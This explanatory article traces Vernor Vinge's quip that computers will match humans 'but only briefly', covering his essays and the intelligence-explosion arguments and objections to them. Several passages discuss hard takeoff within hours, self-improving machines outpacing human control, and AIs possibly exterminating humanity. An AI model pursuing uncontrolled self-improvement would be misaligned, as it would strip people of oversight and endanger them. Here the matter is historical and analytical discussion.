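# Vernor Vinge's line that computers will be as smart as humans, "but only briefly"

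## What does the line say, and who was Vernor Vinge?

"Will computers ever be as smart as humans? Yes, but only briefly" is a remark about artificial intelligence (AI) by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge popularised the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which something more intelligent than people appears and people can no longer foresee what happens next. The remark sums up much of that idea. Vinge used it, with an added "probably", in his essay for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by the American engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

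The joke depends on what the questioner expects. Someone who asks whether computers will "ever" be as smart as humans is treating human intelligence as the end point, and expects to hear either that computers will reach it or that they never will. Vinge answers yes, then adds something the questioner didn't ask, which is how long the two will stay equal. They will be like two cars that are level for a second or so as one overtakes the other.

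Taken seriously, the line contains three claims: machines will reach human level, they will go beyond it, and they will pull clearly ahead soon after reaching it. People who reject the line may be rejecting different claims. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle argued against the possibility of a thinking machine, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, granted that if either was right, the singularity might never come. One could also believe that machines will match people and then stall. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who wrote for the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, expected intelligent machines but thought they would improve gradually, generation by generation, so that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". He therefore disagreed with the word "briefly", though Vinge did not specify how long that meant.

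### Human level, superintelligence and the singularity

"As smart as humans" here means human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Computers overtook people at particular tasks long ago. Chess programs could already beat almost everyone when Vinge wrote in 1993, but nobody thought this made them as smart as humans. A program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else falls far short of human-level AI.

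Superintelligence is a machine, or an enhanced human mind, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge spoke of "superhumanity" and distinguished a weak kind from a strong kind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster, say, a million times faster. Strong superhumanity is a qualitatively better mind. He explained the difference with the example of a dog's mind sped up until it had lived through a thousand years of a dog's life. He found it hard to believe that this would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and he expected the strong kind to be the better guide to what was coming.

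The singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and humans can no longer foresee the future. He explained the word in his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though he added that nothing there need become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The nearest precedent he could find was the rise of humankind among the animals, a comparison he also made in a Wired interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995). The other animals could not foresee cities or vaccines, and Vinge thought people would be just as unable to foresee what followed the singularity, because humans would no longer be the ones inventing things.

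The quip leaves out the idea that the future becomes unpredictable once machines surpass us. A person can accept that machines will match and soon surpass us without accepting that idea. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, told IEEE Spectrum that people would build machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quickly, but that there would be no singularity because runaway growth always meets limits of matter, energy and time.

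### Vinge's life and fiction

Vinge spent most of his working life as a university teacher. According to Richard Sandomir's (2024) New York Times obituary, *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79*, he studied mathematics at Michigan State University and the University of California, San Diego, where he received his doctorate in 1971, and joined San Diego State University in 1972. He began there as a mathematician and moved to computer science after he started "playing with real computers", as he put it. He wrote fiction mainly in the summers until he retired in 2000 to write full time. He died of Parkinson's disease in the La Jolla area of San Diego on 20 March 2024, aged 79.

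Vinge wrote about minds of more or less than human ability from early on. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), one of his first stories, is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence. The novella that made him well known, "True Names" (1981), grew out of an evening in the late 1970s. He had dialled in to the university's computer from home when a stranger began a conversation through a messaging program called Talk. Each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge told Kelly that he finally excused himself by claiming to be a personality simulator, then realised that he had just lived through a science fiction story. In the novella, hackers who hide their real names meet in a shared virtual world, the Other Plane, until the government catches one of them and forces him to help against another. It appeared before William Gibson named such places "cyberspace".

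The singularity is more central to the novels, though they often treat it indirectly. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a murder takes place on an Earth that the rest of humanity left long ago. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, is a space adventure in a galaxy where the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, no intelligence can exist near the galactic core, AI is possible only in a limited form in the Slow Zone around it (where Earth lies), and further out there are superhuman machines and finally something close to gods. This arrangement let Vinge keep characters on a human scale in a story that also had superintelligence. *Rainbows End* (2006), another Hugo winner, is set in a near-future San Diego with drugs that raise intelligence and a cure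 for Alzheimer's disease. One character, known only as Rabbit, may be an AI, but the reader never finds out.

### The 1983 column and the 1993 essay

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense on a panel at the 1982 annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In 2001 he recalled that it had struck him there that if people ever produced an intelligence equal to their own, things would be very different very soon. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the "First Word" column of Omni, a popular science and science fiction magazine. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage as its earliest example of the usage. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

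In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". It would make little difference whether the new minds were made of silicon or DNA. Much of the column is about writing science fiction. Vinge believed that the singularity already troubled science fiction writers, because it made a realistic story about an interstellar future impossible to write. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

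Vinge later found that the word "singularity" had been used before. In the memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of von Neumann's for twenty-five years, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, without quotation marks, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. Vinge took it to be von Neumann's and thought the idea close to his own, with one large difference. Von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technological progress, only a great deal of it, while Vinge thought the essential element was an intellect greater than ours. Without that, he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

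The column was a short magazine piece, and it was Vinge's 1993 essay that made the idea widely known. He presented it on 30–31 March at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Whole Earth Review ran a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge also let anyone copy, translate and distribute the full text free of charge, which must have helped it spread.

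Vinge opens the essay by claiming that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. The connection between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. He wrote at length about merging people with machines, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

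Vinge remarked that most of the argument about computers until then had been over whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human. If the answer was yes, he had "little doubt" that more intelligent ones would follow "shortly thereafter". This is the same idea as the quip, and he wrote it fifteen years before the IEEE Spectrum essay. It rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines that design better ones still. Vinge credited that idea to the British statistician I. J. Good.

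He also didn't think governments could prevent any of this. He argued that every advance in automation is so useful in business, war and even art that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He worried about the result, and thought the physical extinction of the human race was possible. He wrote that he would have been more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

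### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

A prediction that something will happen "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave no probability, and "surprised" allows for the event to come earlier or later.

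Vinge based his dates largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, and he acknowledged that people knew little about how much computing power a human brain has. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, so computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If this second minority was right, Vinge expected hardware improvement to level off early in the 2000s, and there might be no singularity. To his credit, he said in advance what would count against his prediction. By 2010 he could report that hardware was still roughly on schedule.

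The essay contains two deadlines, and people have judged Vinge by both. The first, thirty years from the symposium, passed in March 2023. Sandomir quoted that prediction a year later and observed that it had not come true. The second is the end of 2030, which is still four years away as of December 2026. Vinge allowed more time in conversation, telling Kelly in 1995 that if his ideas were right the singularity would come within fifty years, or by 2045. In print, he stood by 2030 in the 2008 essay, provided that no catastrophe intervened, and in notes for a talk to an AI conference he repeated both ends of the range and held to them (Vinge, 2010).

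Vinge's forecast is about when superintelligence arrives, while his quip is about how long computers stay level with humans, so either could be right without the other. If computers had matched people in 2006 and surpassed them only in 2029, the forecast would have come true, but the quip would have been wrong, since twenty-three years is not brief. If computers instead match people in 2090 and surpass them within a month, the forecast will have been off by sixty years, but the quip will have been right. The forecast is also broader, because enhanced human brains would satisfy it even if no computer ever became as smart as a person.

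In the 2005 lecture, Vinge treated how long the passage through the singularity would take as a separate question, and described two cases. In a soft takeoff the change takes years, and people may still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff it happens without obvious warning and is over very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours. He thought a hard takeoff plausible and perhaps even likely. The 2008 essay that contains the quip also describes a research group whose experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours", a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* highlighted at the time. But Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he told the 2005 audience gave many reasons for hope. He said a hard one would be more like an avalanche or an earthquake, and quite possibly beyond any planning.

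## Did Vinge say it, and where does it first appear?

Vinge did write the line. Its earliest known appearance is in his essay *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), on pages 76 to 82 of the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. Near the end, he takes up the question "Will computers ever be as smart as humans?" and writes that the best answer "is probably 'Yes, but only briefly.'"

This wording comes from the website of Andy Ross, a writer who abridged all the articles in the IEEE Spectrum report. Ross trimmed phrases as well as paragraphs. Gizmodo's 2008 quotation from the essay has "that is, we achieve intelligence amplification", where Ross has "to achieve intelligence amplification". A word or two of Vinge's line may therefore differ in the magazine, and anyone who needs the exact wording would need to check the printed page. Ross is very unlikely to have added the line himself, since he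 was shortening the text and put his own comments at the end of the page, under his initials.

The line usually circulates as a bare question and reply, without the "probably" or the rest of Vinge's sentence, in which he was picking the best of several possible answers. The shorter version is a better joke, but it makes Vinge sound more certain than he was. His "probably" applies to both the "yes" and the "briefly", and it fits the rest of the essay, where he called the singularity "likely" and conceded that if Rodney Brooks was right to doubt that brains work by computation, the objection "could be a showstopper". In a 1997 interview, partly reprinted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he had already told the artist Natasha Vita-More that he did not regard the singularity as a certainty, only as "one of the more plausible scenarios".

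Vinge put the reply in quotation marks, perhaps because he was repeating a joke people already told, his own or someone else's. But quotation marks are also the normal way to present the answer to a quoted question, and he had held the idea behind the reply for fifteen years.

The magazine's editors gave Vinge the last word in an issue that included many doubters, and much of his essay responds to them. Before the line, he borrows an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only humans can do were once a continent, but rising water had reduced them to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. Vinge asks whether any of the islands is safe. After the line, he turns to consciousness, intelligence and emotion, whose definitions people have always disputed. He expects research to answer the questions about them gradually, with each success removing something that turns out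 not to be essential to a mind. Perhaps, he says, researchers will keep removing things until they have nothing left but devices smarter than we are, "and that is the singularity".

Ross's shortened text keeps the joke but gives no argument for it and no hint of how long "briefly" is. Ross cut the full essay's passage about an experiment that transforms the world within hours, so someone who knows the essay only from that copy could reasonably take "briefly" to mean a decade. Gizmodo quoted the passage but left out the joke.

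### Earlier versions of the thought

Vinge's 1993 remark that smarter machines would follow human-level ones "shortly thereafter" has two slightly different wordings. In his text for the NASA symposium, he answered "yes, we can" to the question of whether people could create a machine equal to a human. In the Whole Earth Review version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he answered only "yes". Both versions already contain most of the 2008 line, including the question and answer.

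The 1993 sentence, however, is about what somebody could build next. The first human-level machine might stay at that level for as long as it ran, while its makers worked on a better one. The quip treats "computers" as a single thing that reaches human intelligence and then passes it. The two statements agree if both refer to the best computer in existence at any given time, which is presumably what Vinge had in mind.

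A remark from February 1995 is closer in spirit to the quip. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), Damien Broderick describes a talk Vinge gave to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery. Vinge was responding to Roger Penrose's objection that real intelligence depends on some unknown physics at work in living neurons. He said that if there was nothing mystical about this physics, engineers could master it too, though that might take extra decades. The important question for him was "What do you build five months after that!" He then asked it again with the machine as the builder. As in the quip, Vinge grants the sceptic that human-level AI may be difficult and late, then asks about the months after it arrives, which the sceptic hasn't considered.

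Broderick published his account six years after the talk, and only the words he puts in quotation marks are Vinge's. Broderick also writes, in his own summary, that a human-level machine in charge of its own development would become superhuman in "the blink of an eye", historically speaking. Vinge had used the same phrase in 1993, though, about how suddenly the old rules might stop applying.

Wired published the interview with Kelly a few months after the talk. Vinge told him that if people ever succeeded in making machines "as smart as humans", it was "only a small leap to imagine" that they would "soon thereafter" make, or cause to be made, machines smarter than any human. The 2008 question also uses the words "as smart as humans". The "small leap" is in imagining smarter machines, though the phrase is easy to misread as a claim about the engineering needed to build them. Vinge's claim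 about timing is in the words "soon thereafter".

More often, Vinge skipped the moment of equality. His 1983 column discusses intelligences greater than our own, not ones that merely match us. In the 1997 interview that More reprints, he says that if computing gets good enough, "we will have creatures that are smarter than human", and he goes straight on to what that would mean. He compares Mark Twain with a goldfish. A time traveller who brought Twain to 1997 could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Twain would probably love it, but the goldfish would never understand any of it. Vinge thought people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity. The quip is unusual among his statements because it includes a stage of human-level AI, however brief.

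In the same interview, More quotes Vinge as saying that he would be surprised if the singularity came "before 2004 or after 2030". The 1993 essay and Vinge's 2010 notes both give the first date as 2005, so either Vinge misspoke or somebody copied the number wrongly. An essay that Vinge wrote for publication is better evidence than any of these conversations.

In a 2000 interview with *Fresh Air*, an American public radio programme, Vinge discussed what followed from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. Sandomir quotes him as saying that "we will hit a crossover point", at which computers would match people in intellectual power, provided that somebody could write the programs. Two lines that cross are level only at the crossing, so the image implies that equality will be brief, but Vinge doesn't say so in the words that Sandomir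 quotes.

### Could he have said it before 2008?

No earlier text containing the line has turned up. It does not appear in Vinge's notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), or in an interview he gave to the technology publisher IDG that year. He had little reason to use it in the talk, which was about how the future might go without a singularity.

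Lecture notes are weak evidence about jokes, because speakers often don't write their jokes down. We know of two jokes from Vinge's 1995 talk because Broderick recorded them. Vinge told the audience that some enthusiasts had formed a 2014 Club, then added with a smile that the exact date was 13 May. He also supposed that someone asked to imagine the world shortly after the singularity might look out to the west and say "I don't remember a mountain range out there." So he could have used "Yes, but only briefly" in talks before he put it in a magazine.

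Vinge's own web page of essays and talks does not settle the question. He lists items from 1983 to 2013 but leaves out the essay that contains the line. The page also links to video of two talks, one at Singularity University in 2012 and one to a computing club at San Diego State University in 2013. Both talks came after the essay, so if they contain the line, they show only that he reused it.

Vinge's interview with the technologist David Orban dates from the same year as the essay. Orban recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that they discussed a hard takeoff of about a hundred hours, and that Vinge acknowledged most of his peers did not expect one. Orban's account contains the idea behind "briefly", with a specific duration, but not the joke.

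An earlier use could still turn up, most likely in a 1999 interview in the libertarian science fiction newsletter Prometheus, the complete *Fresh Air* broadcast, Katie Hafner's 2001 profile of Vinge in the New York Times, or an interview in the online magazine 3:AM. If the line appears in one of them, it is up to nine years older than the earliest use found so far, and the case for Vinge as its author becomes stronger. That case would weaken only if the line appeared in somebody else's work before 2008.

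The line may have been a favourite of Vinge's, but he did not use it at every opportunity. The 2008 line isn't in his notes for a 2010 talk to a conference on applications of AI, though it would have suited that audience very well. He wrote out a different exchange, in which his friends now ask, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?", and he replies that he stands by his forecast.

### The obituaries of 2024 and later use

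There is no good evidence that Vinge's obituaries brought the line back into circulation after he died in March 2024. Sandomir's obituary for the New York Times, probably the most widely read, quotes the 1983 column and the 1993 forecast but not this line. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), a short notice in the science fiction trade magazine, also omits it. The notice mentions only the 1993 essay and credits it with introducing the concept of the singularity, which had appeared ten years earlier.

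Other notices relied on the same early texts or explained the idea in their own words. Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* referred to the 1983 comparison with a black hole. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association's *In Memoriam* described the singularity as a point after which humans could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created. This describes a loss of control, whereas Vinge had chosen the word to convey that people could not foresee what lay beyond that point.

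Tributes from people who knew him or loved his books did not use the line either. Brad Templeton, who had interviewed Vinge at Google, wrote at length about him in *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024* and left it out. More's tribute does not have it. The economics writer Noah Smith opened his own, *Go read some Vernor Vinge* (Smith, 2024), with a different Vinge quotation, about learning what one can when only hours remain. Dozens of readers left memories of him under the announcement at the fan news site File 770, and none of them posted the line about computers, though one posted a melancholy passage of his about growing old.

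File 770 also printed part of a tribute by the novelist David Brin, a close friend of Vinge's, who remembered a different saying. According to Brin, Vinge liked to ask "What if we succeed?", and then whether people thought success would finish the matter. This is a little like the quip, since both are about what happens after people reach a goal they treat as final. But Brin was writing about how people in Vinge's stories solve the problems in front of them and then face new ones, so this is a separate remark, not a variant of the line about computers. It also rests on Brin's memory, whereas "Yes, but only briefly" has a published source.

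The claim that Vinge's obituaries revived the line is a guess. If they had, several prominent ones would probably include it, but it is absent from those in the Times and Locus and from the tributes by Templeton, More and Smith. Some other obituary may include it.

The idea behind the line, by contrast, is now argued about daily. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, Noah Smith wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco or read on technology blogs centred on such an explosion and on whether to slow AI progress to prevent one. Smith began with Vinge, whom he called possibly his favourite science fiction author of all time. He introduced the idea with the forecast of 2005 to 2030 and I. J. Good's runaway, in which an AI that crosses some threshold becomes godlike "nearly instantaneously".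 He did not quote Vinge's joke there, though it makes much the same point.

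## Why would machines stay at human level only briefly?

Two arguments support the word "briefly". The argument from continued progress is that whatever brought machines to human level will keep improving them, since human level is not a natural stopping point. The argument from self-improvement is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so machines that do it as well as people will speed up their own development. Vinge used both in 1993 without separating them. But they imply very different speeds of progress, and an objection to the self-improvement argument may not weaken the other.

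### Continued progress

Better chips, better methods and more money might steadily improve machines for decades, until one matches a capable person. Its makers would still have their factories, researchers and investors. Unless something about the human level hinders further progress, their next machine would be better than a person. How long machines stay at human level would then depend on how fast they were improving when they reached it, and slow progress before that point would probably continue after it.

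Nobody has given a convincing reason why machines should stop improving at the human level. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) found no good arguments that humans are near the upper limit of biological intelligence, let alone of machine intelligence. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he thought it plausible that this progression continues beyond people.

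A particular method of building minds might still be unable to go beyond human level. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined Good's argument and called a method "extendible" if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming looks extendible because all known software seems improvable, according to a summary of his case in LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*. Sexual reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that improving it would not obviously produce a genius. Copying a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, might have the same limitation. Engineers could run the copy on faster hardware, but if they didn't understand how it worked, they might not know how to make it wiser.

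Vinge also expected the human-level stage to be brief because he thought the hardware would be ready before the software. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so the first self-aware machine would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If he was right, its makers would have spare computing power as soon as the machine worked, and could use it to run the program faster or to run many copies.

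### Machines that design machines

The best-known statement of the argument from self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, the statistician whom Vinge credited with the idea. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He completed the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to his own note, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*.

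The post also reprints the paragraph in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

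Others had come close to this idea before. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes them in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. In 1949 John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity. Machines below it can build only simpler machines, but those above it can build machines more complex than themselves, so the process can become "explosive". Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good himself had written in 1959 that a machine that was "good enough" could design a better one.

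Good's 1965 argument does not establish how long machines will stay at human level, because it starts from a machine far beyond any human and does not show how anyone gets there from a human-level one. A human-level machine designs machines only about as well as a capable engineer, and capable engineers will have taken many decades to build it. The philosopher Max More made this objection in 1998, observing that humans have always had human-level intelligence, but cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anybody smarter.

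The usual answer is that people can copy and speed up a program, but not an engineer. A company with one human-level machine designer can run as many copies of it as its computers allow, all working day and night. Although More accepted that faster human-like minds would probably follow easily, he doubted that they would get far without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

Vinge supported the argument with a comparison to natural selection. Animals can adapt and in a sense invent, but often only as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to live or die in the real world. Humans can simulate the results of their actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution could. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would bring an equally large change. The comparison is good reason to believe that a new kind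 of mind can change the pace of invention, but it provides no estimate of the next change's size. The rise of humans was also quick only by evolution's standards, since tens of thousands of years separate Stone Age hunters from the first computer.

### A worked example

Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if the machines get better at it faster than the work gets harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky treats Good's intelligence explosion as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence, much as an economist might ask about the returns on reinvested profits.

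Suppose the first step beyond parity takes two years and produces machines that do design work twice as fast. If the next step is no harder, they finish it in one year. The step after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Hutter quotes a version of the argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computing speed doubles every two years *of work*. Once the machines do that work themselves, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the tenth takes about a day and a half, and the whole series takes no more than four years, however many doublings there are. Hutter traces the idea to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The doublings could not go on forever, because the laws of physics limit how much a computer can do. But Hutter thought present computers were so far below those limits that the world could change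 enormously before computers reached them.

Now suppose that each step is also twice as hard as the one before. The machines work twice as fast on a problem twice as hard, so every step takes two years and there is no runaway. More generally, if each step makes the designers *s* times faster and the next step *h* times harder, then each step takes *h*/*s* times as long as the last. With *s* at 2, the whole series takes eight years if *h* is 1.5 and forty years if *h* is 1.9. If *h* is 3, each step takes longer than the last, even though the designers keep getting faster.

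There is some evidence that *h* is large. Robin Hanson noted in 1998 that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up. The engineers' design problems had become harder as the engineers improved, which is roughly the case of steady two-year steps. The evidence isn't decisive, because people were still doing the thinking in those decades and their tools sped up only part of the job.

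Vinge's line requires only that machines keep improving at a reasonable pace, while Good's conclusion requires each step to take less time than the last. If the machines' speed doubled every two years, then ten years after parity they would be doing design work 32 times as fast as people. "Briefly" would then mean a few years, even without an explosion.

### How brief did Vinge think it would be?

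Vinge gave several figures over the years, and they don't all measure the same thing. In 1993 he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity arrived. The hard takeoff in Vinge (2005), perhaps less than 100 hours, is the whole transition through the singularity, so any period when machines were level with people would be only part of it.

In the same lecture, Vinge suggested that a hard takeoff could happen as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup (perhaps an inadvertent one), or as the climax of an arms race. He had sketched the arms race in 1998, in his replies to a symposium on the singularity that Hanson organised. Vinge imagined two countries with rival military programmes, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in a few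 final hours, both take very big risks. He thought this might cause human extinction. For a soft takeoff, he referred his 2005 audience to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

In the 2008 interview with Orban, Vinge gave two reasons for taking a hundred-hour takeoff seriously. He first drew a comparison with natural selection, arguing that even Stone Age humans must have seemed unnaturally quick to the animals they learned to hunt. He also cited Slammer, a computer worm that, as he recalled, had reached nearly every machine it could infect worldwide within about 20 minutes. He thought that a superhuman intelligence that arose on a network might improve itself in an afternoon.

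The Slammer worm is weak evidence for a hard takeoff, because it spread by making identical copies of itself. It shows how fast a finished program can spread, but making a better program is a different problem. Vinge said only that a hard takeoff was "imaginable".

Vinge's shortest figure, four hours, refers to a different period. At the Long Now Foundation in February 2007, he said he wasn't convinced that AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, since human minds can work without massive connectivity. His host then asked how long the dangerous period would last, when AIs would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. "About four hours," Vinge said. He may well have been joking. That period starts when machines become able to kill everyone and ends when they become wise. Neither point is necessarily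 tied to their being as smart as humans, so quoting four hours as Vinge's estimate of "briefly" misquotes him.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

In the 2007 talk, Vinge still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but he described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. Programmers try to exploit more powerful hardware, and their projects fail so badly that the owners have to abandon them. He noted that human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point at once.

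After enough of these failures, customers lose interest in faster chips that no one can use properly, and manufacturers stop hurrying to make them. Moore's Law fails, perhaps long before chips reach any physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. People have superb entertainment and some very large databases but no human-level AI, and in 2040 elderly nerds are still waiting for the singularity.

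In 1998, Vinge had already suggested a rule that could lead to this scenario. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", as he called it, the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If the rule holds and forty doublings of hardware bring software to human level, making software twice as effective would take another forty doublings, or eighty years at one doubling every two years. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he called his wording a "bungle" because he hadn't said how to measure effectiveness.

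The Age of Failed Dreams is a reason to doubt the "yes" in his line, since machines never reach human level in it. The logarithmic rule also casts doubt on "briefly", because machines that reached human level under it could stay close to that level for a lifetime.

Vinge proposed a test for which future was coming. If people kept building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to use unpredictable methods closer to biology, and to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms, he thought the singularity was more likely. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers train on data instead of programming line by line, so by this test the singularity looks more likely.

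### Could people keep up?

Vinge's routes to the singularity also included enhancing human minds. If people became more intelligent along with their machines, computers might remain "as smart as humans" for much longer, because the standard would be rising too. Vinge told Orban that when he met Moravec in 1982, Moravec raised something like this. Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He intended to "ride that curve" himself and expected to understand perfectly well what was going on.

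Vinge hoped that enhancement would let researchers keep up as the runaway approached, even if it did nothing to slow it. He also took seriously a friend's warning that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, which a machine designed from scratch might lack. By 2010 he seemed less sure that people could keep pace with the machines in networks that combine the two. Vinge (2010) observed that the human side of these networks consists of a few billion people at most, while the machine side has far more room to grow.

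Hutter reached the harsher conclusion that enhancement would eventually make the biological brain superfluous. The brain has a fixed capacity, so as a person attached more computing power, the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking. Enhancement might therefore keep some people level with machines for a while by gradually turning them into machines, but it would not help people who remained unenhanced.

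### Friction, experiments and speed

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who took part in Hanson's symposium, objected that nothing works perfectly. In the equations of physics, he said, a simple "resistive term" can always remove a singularity. A quantity *x* that grows at the rate *x*² becomes infinite in a finite time, but with a small drag of 0.001*x*³ it levels off at 1,000. In real life, Benford expected the resistance to come from glitches, power failures and outraged neighbours. He also thought superhuman minds would still need the rest of humanity for their physical power.

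Vinge agreed that nothing has to become infinite. He was curious to see what form the resistance would take, and thought there might be problems nobody had guessed, but also that some barriers thought to be fixed might not be. He disagreed only about dependence, because he expected the new minds to have their own infrastructure soon. Benford's mathematics also gives little support to the idea that machines will stop at human level. If 1 stands for human level in the example, growth ends at a thousand times that, and the drag would have to be a thousand times stronger to hold machines at human level.

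Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for Wired, accepted that machines would probably become smarter than people, possibly well before 2045, but he didn't think much would happen the day after. In *Thinkism*, he used that word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly conceded that a super AI would speed science up, but he expected things like immortality to take many generations of experiments.

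One of Kelly's readers replied that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on detailed computer models of the world, so some experiments are a form of thinking, though the reader admitted that models would not cover everything. Kelly had partly anticipated this reply by arguing that people have to test a model against the thing it represents, which changes at its own pace.

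Kelly's objection is strongest against instant cures and instant nanotechnology, which Vinge's line doesn't promise. It also partly applies to self-improvement, because chips take time to manufacture and new designs take time to test. In the worked example, suppose that three months of the first two-year step are waiting that greater intelligence can't shorten, and that every later step includes the same wait. The first ten steps then take about six years instead of four, and no step takes less than three months. That rules out a hundred-hour takeoff, but machines would still eventually double in speed several times a year.

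Hutter questioned whether doubling in speed counts as becoming more intelligent. If a mind and its whole environment speed up together, the only change the mind notices is that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each thing it observes and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can learn from the same information. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, for example, a perfect player could not improve by thinking faster. Vinge drew a similar distinction between weak and strong superhumanity, and the machines in the worked example reach only the weak kind.

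Weak superhumanity, meaning a human-level mind that runs faster, could still be enough to end parity in practice. Running a thousand times faster, such a mind would do a year's thinking in about nine hours, and most people would hesitate to call it only as smart as they are. But Vinge warned against expecting too much from speed, asking whether a dog's mind run very fast would ever arrive at a human insight.

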